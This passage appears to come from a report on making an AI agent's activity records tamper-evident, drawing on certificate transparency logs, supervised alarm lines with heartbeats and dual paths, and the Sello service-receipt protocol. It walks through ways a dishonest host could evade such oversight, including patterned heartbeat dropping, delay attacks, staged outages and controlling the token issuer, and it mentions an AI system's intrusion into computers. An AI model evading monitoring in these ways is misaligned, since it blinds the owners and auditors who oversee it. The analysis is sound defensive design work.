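| What went wrong | Failures | Ended the log |
|---|---|---|
| The log never included a certificate it had promised to include | 6 | 6 |
| It included certificates too late | 5 | 0 |
| It was unavailable for days | 5 | 3 |
| It signed inconsistent tree heads | 4 | 4 |
| It lost data | 1 | 1 |
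| An entry didn't match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| An intruder got the signing key | 1 | 1 |

Late inclusion is the mildest of these, and a monitor can detect it from each entry's timestamp. *TrustAsia CT2025A and CT2025B MMD Violations* (Ayer, 2025) reports that in July 2025 an entry in one of TrustAsia's newer logs was still missing from the tree almost 44 hours after its timestamp. But the timestamp may not be enough to prove a violation, because Chrome's deadline applies only to promises that a log has issued. Without a copy of the promise, an outsider has little evidence to dispute an operator who denies issuing one. In May 2026 Ayer found late entries in a log that had applied to join Chrome's list, and the operator replied that it had never returned promises for them. Ayer (2026) raised the issue on the mailing list in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*.

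The theft of the signing key in May 2020 is the only case in the table that involved an attacker. DigiCert discovered the theft itself and announced it the next day. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, thought the intruder hadn't realised what the key was. Monitors watching the tree could not have detected the theft, because a promise forged with the key has a valid signature and does not change the tree.

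Ayer also doesn't list deliberate deception by an operator among the causes, although he couldn't establish the cause of four failures. The record is therefore good evidence that outsiders catch careless operators, sometimes within hours, but much weaker evidence that they catch dishonest ones. Venafi's log gave its bad tree head to nine monitors, whereas an operator attacking the bank's customer would hide the bad tree head from every monitor. Google tests logs with its own certificates, but an operator can recognise these and handle them correctly. Chrome's auditing of promises comes closer to catching dishonest operators because it starts from promises that browsers have received. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) dates this auditing to March 2021.

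### Newer logs, and witnesses at last

Ayer attributes at least six of the failures to logs that promise to include a certificate before they add it to the tree. He recommends that a log return no promise until it has signed and stored a tree head that covers the certificate. An overloaded log would then slow down instead of losing certificates it had promised to include.

Filippo Valsorda proposed a newer log format in 2023, in which the log publishes its tree as plain files. Each promise to include an entry states the entry's position, so the log must assign the position before making the promise. Let's Encrypt (2025), a certificate authority that also runs logs, found logs in this format cheaper to operate and more reliably available. Publication can still lag behind the promise, so DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, limited the delay to one minute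 for the new logs, which cuts the longest uninspected period from two days to two minutes.

At first, Chrome also required one promise from a log of the older type, in case the new software failed everywhere at once. By November 2025, three operators ran approved logs in the new format, and DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping this requirement. Under the proposal, certificates could omit the older log's promise from mid-March 2026 at the earliest. Let's Encrypt was already winding down its older logs.

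Witness signatures are due to arrive with a larger change to how certificates are issued. The IETF's Internet-Draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) makes logging part of issuing. Each authority keeps a log of everything it issues, other parties check that log and countersign its state, and the certificate consists of those signatures and an inclusion proof. A certificate can't exist outside the log in this scheme, so no log has to promise to add it later. Google (2026) plans to invite operators of existing logs to help start the public version in early 2027. Until then, countersigning on the public web lacks the kind of track record, including failures, that the older logs have built up.

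### Records that the holder would rather lose

The cryptography would work as well for the shop owner's agent as for certificates. The host could send each record's hash to two independent logs, and witnesses could countersign the tree heads without seeing a customer's data. This would protect the owner and her auditor much better against being shown different versions of the same log.

Getting the records into the logs is harder than getting certificates into them. A website's owner wants her certificate logged because browsers turn visitors away without the logs' promises. The host holding record 6 has the opposite interest. If it never submits the record, no browser complains, and the owner relying on the records doesn't see what happened. A false certificate also has to reach its victim to do any damage, and it carries the log's promise as evidence, whereas suppressing a record does damage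 without giving the owner any such evidence.

Even for certificates, the incentive to log works only where somebody checks. For years, certificates not meant for browsers could go unlogged. Chrome eventually ordered certificate authorities to start logging all website certificates by 15 June 2026, according to DigiCert.

Something similar might work for an agent if an outside party refused to act without a promise. The shop's bank could reject the £400 payment unless the request came with proof that two logs had accepted a record of it. (Sello, covered in a later section, takes a related approach by having the outside services sign receipts.) Opening the payroll file involves no outside party, because the file is on the host's own machine. The owner could also refuse to pay for any hour without logged records, but that would only give the host a reason to log something for every hour, not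 necessarily record 6.

The deadline has a similar gap because it starts only when a log accepts a submission. Even a one-minute limit would not have shortened OpenAI's delay in forwarding its Medicare finding unless somebody had submitted the write-up to a log.

Certificates also have more readers than an agent's records do. Thousands of site owners have a reason to check the logs, and any of them can recognise a certificate they didn't order. An agent's records may interest only one customer and one auditor, and if the log holds only hashes, nobody else can tell what the records contain. Outsiders could still confirm that no entries were removed and that everyone was shown the same log.

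Finally, somebody has to choose the logs. Browser makers choose them for the web, and Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* lets Chrome remove a log at any time and for any reason. An AI operator that picked its own log could pick a lenient one, so the customer or the regulator would have to choose instead. They would also need each record in at least two logs. With only one, a flipped bit like Yeti's would force them to either accept the operator's excuse or throw out the evidence.

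## Supervised alarm lines: regular signals and two paths

Certificate logs can expose an operator who rewrites a record, but not one who never submits it. Burglar alarms have a simpler version of this problem. If a burglar cuts the telephone line before breaking in, the alarm signal never reaches the monitoring centre, and a centre that expects signals only during burglaries will assume nothing is wrong. Alarm companies therefore *supervise* the line. The equipment in the building sends signals even when nothing is wrong, and the centre treats a missing signal as an event.

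A small current can do this job on a dedicated wire. UFGS, a collection of American specifications for government buildings, requires an alarm when a supervision current of 0.5 to 30 milliamperes changes by more than 5%. For digital lines, it requires the equipment at both ends to exchange data at least every two seconds. Most alarms now travel over telephone, internet and mobile networks that other people run, so the centre has to rely on regular messages, or heartbeats.

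### How long a cut line may go unnoticed

The European standard EN 50136-1 covers the connection between a building's alarm system and the receiving centre. The text published by the Slovenian standards body SIST (2012) has six single-path categories (SP1 to SP6) and four dual-path categories (DP1 to DP4). A dual-path system must use *diverse technology*, meaning that a failure or tampering at one point can't disable both paths.

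The categories differ mainly in *reporting time*, the longest time allowed between a fault and the centre learning of it. *Guidance on fire alarm routing connections to an ARC and relevant standards* (2023), from Britain's Fire Industry Association (FIA), gives a range of 32 days to 90 seconds. The table lists the British reporting times for a failure of the whole connection.

| Single path | Dual path | The centre learns of a total failure within |
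|---|---|---|
| SP2 | DP1 | 25 hours |
| SP3 | DP2 | 31 minutes |
| – | DP2+ (a British addition) | 11 minutes |
| – | DP3 | 4 minutes |
| – | DP4 | 3 minutes |

The figures for DP3 and DP4 come from *Intruder alarm systems* (2022), a guide by RISCAuthority, a group of British insurers. The others come from *Alarm Signalling Standards* by CSL, which sells signalling equipment, and FIA confirms the 25 hours for SP2. If a burglar cuts an SP2 line on Saturday evening, the centre may not notice until Sunday night. Most insurers would expect a commercial building to have DP3 or DP4.

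In fire alarm systems, the centre also sends an acknowledgement back to the panel in the building. If the centre doesn't confirm an alarm, the panel shows a fault. This helps when somebody is there to read the panel, but it is less useful in an empty shop or on a server controlled by the company that cut the connection.

Supervision alone doesn't stop a burglar who replaces the transmitter with a box that sends "all is well" every minute. The standard counters this with authentication, an exchange of a code that shows nobody has substituted similar equipment. The code has to change each time so that a burglar can't replay an old one. CENELEC's *EN 50136-1:2012/A1:2018* (2018), an amendment to the standard, requires keys of at least 128 bits and regular automatic key changes, according to its catalogue summary. iTeh Standards' *Alarm systems*, a summary of the accompanying guidelines, lists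 key management and access control as mandatory for SP4 to SP6, DP3 and DP4.

Attackers can sometimes substitute a device without visiting the building. *Discovering and Understanding the Security Hazards in the Interactions between IoT Devices* (2018) describes attacks on smart-home platforms that remotely replace a customer's device with a "phantom" one, which then sends the customer whatever data the attacker likes.

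### The arithmetic of missed signals

Suppose the shop owner's logging program sends her a signed heartbeat every minute, or 1,440 a day. Each has an independent 1% chance of being lost in the network. About 14 a day won't reach her, so she can't investigate every loss.

Instead she could wait for several misses in a row. A false alarm then needs a heartbeat that arrives followed by $r$ that don't. If $p$ is the chance of losing one, the expected number of false alarms a day is

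$$1440 \times (1-p) \times p^r.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $r = 3$ this comes to about 0.0014, or one false alarm in roughly two years.

| Misses in a row before she acts | She notices a cut line within | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 14 a day |
| 2 | 2 minutes | One a week |
| 3 | 3 minutes | One in 2 years |
| 4 | 4 minutes | One in 190 years |

Waiting for one more missed signal delays her by a minute and makes false alarms a hundred times rarer. A centre that watches 10,000 such lines would still get about 14 false alarms a day under the three-miss rule.

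These figures are too optimistic for most real connections, because losses come in clusters. A router that takes ten minutes to restart loses ten heartbeats in a row. If that happens once a month, the owner gets twelve false alarms a year from restarts alone. The history of outages on her line matters more than the rate of random loss when she sets the rule.

A dishonest host can also evade the three-miss rule by dropping two heartbeats, delivering the third, and repeating this all day. The owner never misses three in a row. But the heartbeats that arrive are numbered 3, 6, 9 and so on, so she can tell by midnight that 960 are missing when she expected 14. Chance can't explain this, since it would rarely move the daily total more than about ten from 14.

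She can also act before midnight, whenever six or more heartbeats go missing within one clock hour. Random losses would trigger this rule about once in three and a half years, and she would catch the host within about a quarter of an hour. A host could evade it by dropping only five heartbeats an hour, but that adds up to 120 a day, so she still needs a daily count to catch slow attacks.

Because the schedule is fixed, the owner could detect most of this by counting the heartbeats that arrive. Sequence numbers also help protect against replayed heartbeats and let the owner tell a late heartbeat from a lost one.

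An intermediary can also delay heartbeats without dropping any. TLS, the usual encryption for internet connections, protects the content and order of messages but sets no deadline for their arrival. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) cites earlier work showing that TLS alone doesn't protect internet-connected devices against delay attacks. Suppose the host holds each heartbeat one second longer than the previous one. The heartbeats arrive 61 seconds apart instead of 60, with no numbers missing, and after a day they are nearly 24 minutes late. To notice the delay, the owner has to compare the signed time in each heartbeat with her own clock instead of timing the gaps between arrivals.

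### Hiding the alarm among the heartbeats

Counting is effective against a host that drops messages without knowing what they contain. But if the host can recognise the message that reports the payroll file, it needs to drop only that one, and one more loss among 14 looks normal.

*Logic Bugs in IoT Platforms and Systems* (2019) describes this weakness in a Merkury security camera, which sends motion alerts over an unencrypted connection and heartbeats over a separate, encrypted one. An attacker who controls the wireless router, or who can jam the right signals, can block the alerts and let the heartbeats through, so the camera appears to be working. The camera stores undelivered alerts only when it is disconnected, so its owner never receives the blocked ones, even after the attacker stops.

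The solution is to use one message for both purposes. Every minute the sender transmits an encrypted message that means either "all is well" or "alarm", and the carrier must not be able to tell which. This takes some care:

- Both messages must have the same length, so the sender pads the shorter one.
- An alarm must wait for its turn in the schedule, because an extra message between two heartbeats would give it away.
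- The encryption must produce a different result each time, even for the same text. Otherwise "all is well" would look the same every minute, and the alarm would be the one message that looked different.
- The recipient's acknowledgements must follow the same rules.

The carrier then has to guess. If the network itself loses no messages, the carrier can drop 1% of them and have this pass for normal loss, but that gives it only a 1% chance of dropping the alarm. To have a 90% chance, it must drop 90% of all messages, and the owner will notice within minutes.

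The sender can make guessing even harder by repeating the alarm in every heartbeat until the owner acknowledges it. To hide the alarm, the host then has to stop every later heartbeat as well. If it keeps to its pattern of dropping two in three, the alarm arrives at most two minutes late.

A fixed schedule adds delay and uses extra bandwidth. If messages go out once a minute, an alarm waits half a minute on average. With the two-second exchange in the American specification, the wait hardly matters. *Spying on the Smart Home* (2017) tested how much delay seven household devices could tolerate when their traffic went out at a fixed rate. The Amazon Echo, a voice assistant, tolerated the least, an average of 0.6 seconds per packet. A sleep monitor still worked at 6.2 seconds. Most reports about an AI agent could wait longer than that.

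The sender has to make every message large enough to hold the records from the busiest minute, even when the agent is idle. Agent Flight Recorder stores about 512 bytes per event, so an agent that acts once a second would need a message of about 30 kilobytes every minute, or 44 megabytes a day, which most connections can handle. If the records don't fit, the message could carry only the alarm and a hash of the records, and the sender could send the records later.

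#### A staged outage

Encryption hides a message's contents, but the carrier may already know what happened. The shop's host runs the machine, so it can see the agent open the payroll file and cut the connection before the next heartbeat goes out. A burglar doesn't need to read the alarm signal either, since he knows when he will break in. In both cases, the recipient sees an outage and can't tell what the missing messages would have contained. A careful host might stage a few harmless outages in the weeks before, so that the important one looks like part of a pattern.

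The owner can learn more once the connection returns. If the sender stores what it couldn't deliver, as the nuclear monitoring stations do, an outage only delays the report. After an ordinary network fault, the missing records should arrive with their numbers in order. If the host reports that it has lost them too, the owner has more reason to be suspicious, although a power cut can damage a disk and a connection at the same time.

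### A second path

An outage is harder to stage when the report also travels by a second path. How much the second path helps depends on whether the sender signs its messages.

If messages are signed, the owner needs only one of her $n$ paths to be honest, because she can act on any fresh message with a valid signature, whichever path it took.

Without signatures, a dishonest carrier can deliver a false "all is well", and the owner has to go by the majority. The honest paths must then outnumber the dishonest ones, so to withstand $d$ dishonest carriers she needs at least $2d+1$ paths. With two unsigned paths, she can see that they disagree but not which one to believe. To withstand two dishonest carriers, she needs five paths without signatures and only three with them. (This assumes that none of the carriers can get at the signing key.)

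Redundancy also protects against ordinary faults. Fire alarm connections have to work 98% of the time under the standard that FIA describes, and FIA says that two paths which each work 96% of the time can achieve this. If the paths fail independently, they do much better:

$$1 - 0.04^2 = 99.84\%.$$

That leaves about 14 hours a year with no connection, compared with 350 hours for one path alone. But if a tenth of each path's downtime comes from a shared fault, that fault disconnects both paths for 35 hours a year, and separate faults that happen to overlap add about 11 more. Total downtime more than triples to 46 hours, and a third path with the same shared fault could remove only the 11 hours caused by overlap.

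FIA gives a common example in which the two paths share equipment inside the building. One path uses the telephone line and the other uses the office network. If somebody later converts the telephone line to run over the internet, both paths depend on the same local equipment. One failure there stops both, so the second path brings no benefit. Even without a conversion, the people who run the office network can change a firewall or unplug a cable without knowing that the alarm depends on it.

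Two radio paths can have the same problem outside the building. FMJ, a trade magazine for building managers, blames many false alarms on installers who use mobile networks for both paths. In remote areas with few base stations, both are more likely to fail at the same time. According to *How reliable is the signalling to the monitoring centre?* by NSI, an inspectorate that approves British alarm companies, a typical dual-path system combines a cable with a mobile connection.

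Two signalling paths that use different technologies can still fail together if one supplier provides both. BT Redcare, a British signalling service, sold a single-path and a dual-path product, and Mondaq's *BT Redcare alarm signalling update* told users of either to move to another system before 1 August 2025. Aviva's *Closure of BT Redcare Operations* told the insurer's customers that a certified DP3 system would count as an equivalent replacement. Customers had notice of the closure, but if the service had stopped suddenly, those with two paths could have lost both.

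For an AI agent, the most important point of failure that two paths can share is the operator. The shop's host could send reports through two internet companies, one by cable and one by radio, and still stop both paths with a single command, because both begin on its machine. Under the European standard's test for diverse technology, these count as one path, since tampering at one point stops both.

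Burglar alarm installers deal with this by controlling where the paths begin. RISCAuthority recommends putting the control and signalling equipment out of sight, inside the area the alarm protects, so an intruder can't reach it without setting off a full alarm. A similar arrangement for the agent would be a sealed recorder with its own mobile connection, or reports from a party outside the host's control, such as the shop's bank. Insurers usually also want a siren outside the building, which neighbours can hear without any network.

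### What to do about silence

British alarm centres treat the loss of one path as a fault and the loss of both as a possible burglary. According to the catalogue summary, CENELEC's amendment lets the parties agree to delay reporting a single-path fault by up to 96 hours. If both paths fail while the alarm is set, the centre counts it as a confirmed alarm and can call the police, which normally requires two separate alarm signals.

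Staff must also be able to tell which kind of alarm they have. The American specification (UFGS) requires a link failure to look clearly different from other alarms, and SMC (2024), a monitoring company, has separate procedures for confirmed intruder alarms, path failures and other faults. An AI developer's security team would need the same separation, because an intrusion report and a monitor that has stopped reporting call for different first steps, though both may be urgent.

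False alarms limit how strict the recipient can be. Peel Regional Police's *Alarm Response Policy* (2022) reports that the Canadian force received 22,763 alarm calls in 2013, of which only 2% were valid. Another force spent about 8,000 hours in a year on 15,500 alarms, or about half an hour on each, according to Blue Line's *Monitoring firms assess the move to verified response*. Several Canadian forces have since asked for verification before they send anyone. When a line goes silent, verification may be difficult, because whoever cut the alarm signal may have cut the camera's connection too.

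In England and Wales, police stop responding to a building's intruder alarm after three false calls in twelve months, as NSI explains. The national rule, quoted by Devon & Cornwall Police, gives the customer at least 14 days' written notice. The rule can penalise customers with good equipment. SecurityWorldMarket's *Important guidance on preventing dual path transmission failure* (2025) reports advice from the British Security Industry Association, a trade body, that several short failures of a dual-path (DP3 or DP4) system can produce several confirmed alarms and lose the customer police response. A single-path system with the same faults would not generate confirmed alarms. The association suggests considering whether path failures should trigger a confirmed alarm and, if the faults persist, moving to a slower category with the insurer's consent.

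This is reasonable for a building with bad mobile reception, but a patient burglar could exploit it by disrupting both paths three times in a year, for a little over four minutes each time, and waiting for the police to withdraw. Even without a formal rule, if the shop's host lets the heartbeats fail every few days, the owner will eventually stop asking why.

How much effort a silence deserves depends partly on how often silences are accidental and how much catching a deliberate one would save. Suppose that both of the owner's paths fail together by accident four times a year, and that somebody cuts them deliberately once in fifty years. Then 200 of every 201 silences are accidental. If each costs her £50 to investigate, she spends about £10,000 for every deliberate one she finds. That is worthwhile if catching it would save her more than £10,000, which it might for a payroll file and clearly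 would for a nuclear test or an AI system that breaks into other people's computers.

She can also set up the system to restrict the agent automatically when reports stop arriving. For example, she could give the agent access to her bank for ten minutes at a time and renew it only after receiving a complete set of reports. If the reports stop, the payments stop soon afterwards, even if she is asleep. However, an ordinary network fault would also stop her payments, and a supplier may have to wait for his £400. An agent that controls a building's heating or a patient's medication may do more harm by halting than by running unobserved for an hour, so the default there should be to hand control to a person or a simpler system. Cutting off bank access also doesn't protect the payroll file, which is on the host's own machine.

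She can't tell from any of this who or what caused the silence. The host may have cut the line, a builder may have dug through it, or the logging program may have crashed. The fault may even be at her end, as it was when OpenAI's email sat unread in an inbox at Services Australia. The cause was also unclear when Russian monitoring stations went silent in 2019.

Receipts can narrow down where a heartbeat went missing. Suppose each carrier signs a receipt for every heartbeat it receives from the previous carrier, and the host has the network company's receipt for heartbeat 500 but not for 501. Either the host never sent 501, or the company received it and refused to sign. The missing receipt narrows the fault to these two parties but doesn't show which one is responsible.

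The owner and the host could agree in advance that the host is responsible for any silence on its side of the connection, whatever the cause. Chrome similarly retires a faulty certificate log without judging its operator's motives. The host would reasonably want an allowance for ordinary faults, perhaps an hour a month. But a dishonest host could save that hour for when the agent opens the payroll file, so the allowance should excuse only late delivery, and the host should still have to hand over the missing records afterwards.

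## Sello: receipts signed by the services an agent calls

The shop host can tamper with almost anything on its own machine, but it can't easily reach the bank that receives the agent's £400 payment order, and the bank knows what the agent asked for. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello that uses such outside services. Each service that an agent calls writes a receipt for the call, encrypts it for the agent's owner, signs it with the service's own key and publishes it in a public log.

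Juan Figuera, an independent researcher, compares this to Apple's Find My network. An AirTag has no internet connection, so it can't report its own location. Strangers' iPhones detect it and send encrypted reports that only the tag's owner can read.

Signing by the receiving side is not new. Figuera writes that Signet, an open-source project, has let servers sign their responses with their own keys since version 0.4, although he doesn't credit Signet with this property in his comparison table. He claims it is new to combine such signing with encryption to the owner, a public log, and a way for the owner to find her receipts in that log.

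### One payment from start to finish

The owner first creates a key pair for encryption and keeps the private key to herself. An agent that uses an online service normally presents an *authorization token*, a short text that shows what the agent may do. A token issuer, such as a login server the bank trusts, creates and signs the token. In Sello, the token also contains the owner's public key and a list of logs.

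When the agent orders the payment, the bank does the following:

1. It verifies the issuer's signature on the token.
2. It makes the payment, or refuses to.
3. It writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, a hash of the request, a hash of the answer, the outcome (success, error or denied) and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, which it takes from the token.
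5. It adds a readable header with a hash of the token, the identifier of its own signing key and the log's address, and signs the whole.
6. It sends the result to the log, which returns an inclusion proof.

Some days later the owner wants to know what her agent did:

1. She hashes her copy of the token and asks each log for the receipts with that hash.
2. She checks that the address in each header is that of the log she asked, and verifies the inclusion proof against a root that outside witnesses have countersigned.
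3. She looks up the bank's public key in a registry and verifies the signature.
4. She decrypts the receipt with her private key.

Figuera suggests comparing the host's log with the receipts. The bank's receipt remains even if the host deletes the payment from its log, and if the log lists a payment with no receipt, the owner has a reason to ask about it. The same comparison could test a model's self-report about the calls it made.

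The receipt contains only hashes of the request and the answer, so the owner can't learn from it alone that the payment was for £400. She needs to get the request from somewhere else, such as the host's log, and can then check it against the hash. If the host won't provide it, she can hash likely requests until one matches or, more simply, read her bank statement. A service that sends no statements could put the details in an optional field of the receipt.

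### Why the host can't swap in its own key

The agent runs on the host's machine, so the host handles the token. The host might try to replace the owner's public key with its own, so that the bank would encrypt the receipts for the host and the owner couldn't read them. But changing the token invalidates the issuer's signature, so the bank would reject the token. The host also can't forge receipts, because it doesn't have the bank's signing key. Another service can't sign the bank's encrypted receipt as its own, because it would have to put its own key identifier in the header, and decryption fails if the header has changed.

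This protection depends on the host not controlling the token issuer. Figuera lists the services' signing keys and the owner's private key as secrets the attacker doesn't have, but doesn't list the issuer's key. A host that also runs the login server could issue a second valid token containing the host's own encryption key. The owner would search for the hash of the token she knows and find nothing.

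Honest issuers can cause a similar problem. Many tokens expire quickly, and if the issuer sends each new one only to the host, the owner won't know which hashes to search for. She could still download the log and try her private key on every receipt in it, but it would be easier to have the issuer send her a copy of each token.

Sello also relies on a trusted registry of services. In the current version, the registry is a signed file that matches keys to services, and whoever signs it could list a false key under the bank's name. Figuera calls the file a stopgap.

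### Revoking a stolen key by the log's time

If an intruder steals the bank's signing key, the bank revokes it. Receipts from before the theft should remain valid, so the owner needs to know how old each receipt is. She can't rely on the time inside the receipt, because a thief can write any time there. Sello instead uses the time the log added the receipt, and rejects receipts logged at or after revocation.

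Suppose an intruder steals the key on 3 June and the bank revokes it from noon on 10 June. The host gets hold of the stolen key and wants to explain missing money with a false receipt for an old payment.

| Receipt | Time inside the receipt | Time in the log | Judged by the receipt's time | Judged by the log's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 20 May | 20 May | Valid | Valid |
| Forged and backdated | 20 May | 12 June | Valid | Rejected |
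| Forged before the revocation | 5 June | 5 June | Valid | Valid |
| Genuine, but logged late | 10 June, 11.59 am | 10 June, 12.01 pm | Valid | Rejected |

The log's time exposes the backdated receipt, but not the one forged on 5 June, after the theft but before the bank revoked the key. The bank could reject that forgery by dating the revocation from 3 June, but this would also reject every genuine receipt from the same week. Owners may keep a copy of the registry for up to 24 hours, so some will accept a revoked key for up to a day.

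Under this rule, the owner has to trust the log's clock instead of the service's. Sello's reference log is Rekor, run by Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. According to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, the time in Rekor's first version comes from the log's clock and is not part of the hashed tree, so it can change without anyone detecting it. Witnesses who check the tree wouldn't notice a false time, so a dishonest log operator could still backdate the forged receipt.

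Rekor's second version avoids this by getting the time from a separate timestamping authority. But according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, it no longer accepts entries in COSE, the signature format Sello uses. A service would have to repackage its receipts for the new version or use the old one, which Sigstore plans to eventually close to new entries after a year's notice.

Sigstore already did something close to the revocation by log time that Figuera presents as new. Its software can use the time recorded in Rekor to check that a short-lived certificate was still valid when somebody signed with it.

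### Measured speed

A complete receipt in its signed envelope takes 467 bytes, including 282 for the encrypted body and 112 for the header. Figuera timed the software on an Apple M2 laptop in runs of 1,000 receipts. The median time was about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. The slowest 1% took more than about 1.5 milliseconds to create and 1.0 to verify. A service that handles 1,000 calls a second would therefore use a little under half of one processor core for receipts, and an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

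These figures come from a mock log inside the same program, so they don't include network delay, which Figuera didn't measure. Rekor's second version takes a few seconds to respond because it collects entries into batches. The agent doesn't have to wait if the service submits its receipts in the background, as Figuera recommends.

The tests show that the cryptography's overhead is low enough, but they don't test the design against an attacker. The arguments for its security are informal and rely on the properties of standard cryptography. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero, so there is no experience from real use either. Pkg Stats' *sello*, a copy of the project's own description of version 0.1.15, lists checking live Rekor proofs among the work still to do.

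### Calls that leave no receipt

The bank can confirm only the payment out of the eight actions the shop's agent took that morning, because the others took place on the host's own machine. Figuera calls this the most fundamental limitation of his design, because an owner who finds no receipts can't tell whether the agent was idle or was working where no service signs receipts. The host can also avoid receipts by choosing services that don't use Sello, such as an email provider that hasn't adopted it.

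The owner would be better off keeping the payroll with an outside company that issues receipts. If the agent requested the file with its token and the company refused, the company would still issue a receipt, with "denied" as the outcome. A break-in would not produce a receipt if the intruder presented no valid token, because the service takes the owner's key from that token. Sello would therefore probably not have recorded the Medicare intrusion, and Services Australia's server logs would still have been the independent evidence.

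Receipts can also get lost on the way to the log. The bank makes the payment before it writes the receipt, and with background submission the agent may get its answer before the bank sends the receipt. If the bank's server crashes after making the payment but before sending the receipt, the payment stands and there may be no receipt. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), a draft standard for communicating with such logs, tells submitters who need to detect lost entries to check for the log's confirmation themselves. In Sello the submitter is the bank, so the owner depends on the bank to check.

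### Services that help the host

A service has its own signing key, so it can sign a false receipt. A delivery firm that wants to help the host could confirm a booking that never took place. Figuera's answer is to compare receipts from different services. A real booking would probably also have involved a payment, so a missing receipt from the bank would suggest that the booking is false. This works only if the action involves several services, at least one of them is honest, and the services are separate from the host. If a cloud company runs the agent as well as the storage, database and email that the agent uses, all those receipts come from the same company.

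A dishonest service can also report one real event twice by encrypting and signing it again. To catch this, Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they have the same signing key, token, action type and hashes, and the same time to the second. The service can get around this rule by changing the time by a few seconds. The rule can also make the owner count two real orders as one, if the agent places identical orders in the same second and gets identical answers. Including an order number in each answer would prevent this by making the hashes different.

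### Ten receipts out of twenty

Suppose the log holds twenty receipts for the owner's agent but returns only ten. All ten have valid signatures and inclusion proofs, and nothing in them shows that the others exist. The log's operator may be hiding the other ten, or its search index may have missed them. Rekor's first version doesn't index arbitrary header fields such as Sello's token hash, and its second version has no search index. The owner may also miss receipts that are in another log that the owner didn't query. Figuera offers three remedies.

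The log could sign a statement that these ten were all the receipts it had for the token when the tree had a certain size. If an eleventh receipt from before that point turned up later, the owner could prove the statement false, but the signature wouldn't help her find that receipt. Figuera sees the draft by Birkholz and colleagues as a step towards such signed answers, but its June 2026 version, now awaiting publication as an RFC, has no search function. A client can fetch the log's keys, register an entry and retrieve a confirmation by its entry number.

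A search index that readers can verify would be better than a signed promise. Transparency-dev's *Verifiable Index* describes an experimental index that lets readers check each answer and confirm that the index matches the log. The software was still an in-memory prototype in August 2025 (Transparency-dev, 2025). Sigstore also plans a verifiable index for Rekor.

The owner could also download the whole log and search it herself. If the root she rebuilds from the entries matches the one the witnesses signed, she can be sure that no entries are missing. With a million new receipts a day, she would have to download about 467 megabytes daily, which is a lot for a shop that wants to find eight of them. A company that monitors logs could download the log once for many customers, but they would then have to trust its answers.

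In the third remedy, the bank sends each receipt to several independent logs and the owner queries them all. A log can then hide a receipt only if all the others hide it too. The signed header in the current format has room for only one log address, and the owner rejects a receipt from any other log, so the bank would have to sign a separate copy for each log. Signing takes under half a millisecond per copy, so this would be practical.

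Sequence numbers for each token would expose gaps, whether the log had hidden a receipt or the bank had lost it, but Sello's receipts don't have them. Even with numbers, the owner wouldn't learn about a call for which the bank deliberately used none. (The next section covers a proof that submitted records can't establish their own completeness.)

### Heartbeat receipts

Figuera sketches a remedy for an agent that produces no receipts, but he has neither specified nor built it. The token would name a few services as an "anchor set", and each would issue a heartbeat receipt at regular intervals, whether or not the agent had called it. He argues that a heartbeat missing during a session would be positive evidence of suppression. He concedes that the operator could drop the heartbeats, and suggests sending some directly to the owner as a partial fix.

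It is not clear what the owner would learn from these heartbeats. If the bank issues them without involving the host, the host can't stop them, but they will also arrive on time while the agent reads the payroll file. They show that the bank and the log are working, which was not in doubt. If they depend on a signal from the agent's machine, a missing heartbeat shows that the connection failed, which could have the same innocent causes as a silent alarm line. In either case, the host can let the agent do what it likes on the local disk without interfering with the heartbeats.

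A heartbeat would be more useful if it included the number of receipts issued so far. If the bank reported seventeen, the owner would notice if the seventeenth hadn't reached her. Sequence numbers alone can't reveal that the latest receipt is missing. At the size of an ordinary receipt, one heartbeat a minute would take about 670 kilobytes a day for each pair of agent and anchor service. A million agents with one anchor each would add about 670 gigabytes a day to the public logs.

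### What strangers can read in the log

Sello encrypts the body of a receipt but not the header, so anyone can see which service signed a receipt, when the log added it, and which other receipts belong to the same token. A stranger doesn't learn the owner's name, but could still infer something about the owner from a token used at a bank, a law firm and a clinic within an hour. Competitors could also count how many agents call a service each day.

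The services themselves can learn more, because they receive the token and know the customer. The bank can hash the token, search the log and discover that the shop's agent also deals with another bank. A separate token for each service would prevent this, but the owner would have to keep track of more tokens.

Figuera requires at least 128 random bits in each token, so that strangers can't guess one and look up its receipts. He also suggests *private information retrieval*, a way to query a database without revealing which entry one wants, to hide the owner's searches from the log's operator. Anybody who downloads the log could still see the headers.

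### Why a service would sign

A service that joins Sello has to run extra software, reveal how much business it does with agents, and give customers signed evidence they could use against it. Figuera says no service would do this in 2026, but he sees three ways that might change.

One is regulation. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep the logs for six months. Figuera thinks that Sello could satisfy these duties, and that services could encrypt a second copy of each receipt for a regulator, who could then read it without the owner's cooperation. But the duties fall on those who build or use the AI system, so lawmakers would have to write a new rule to cover a bank that merely receives a call from one.

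A second incentive for services to sign receipts is reputation, if owners will pay more for services that do. The third is payment, if the systems agents pay through settle only with services that issue receipts. Figuera doesn't discuss x402, a protocol for charging for individual web requests, which already has an optional receipt extension called *Signed Offers & Receipts*. The extension gives sellers their own reasons to use it: customers can prove that their reviews come from real purchases, and both sides have evidence if they later disagree about the terms.

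These receipts would give the shop owner much less protection than Sello's. They contain the web address, the payer's wallet address, the payment network and the time, but no hash of the request or the answer. The seller issues one only after a successful payment, so a refused request leaves none. The seller sends the receipt to the agent with the answer, and the host can delete it because the agent runs on the host's machine. The seller could send a copy to a log of the owner's choice with little extra work, but the benefits that x402 promises sellers come from the buyer having the receipt, whether or not the owner ever sees it.

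## Hearsay: testing logs kept by an agent's own software

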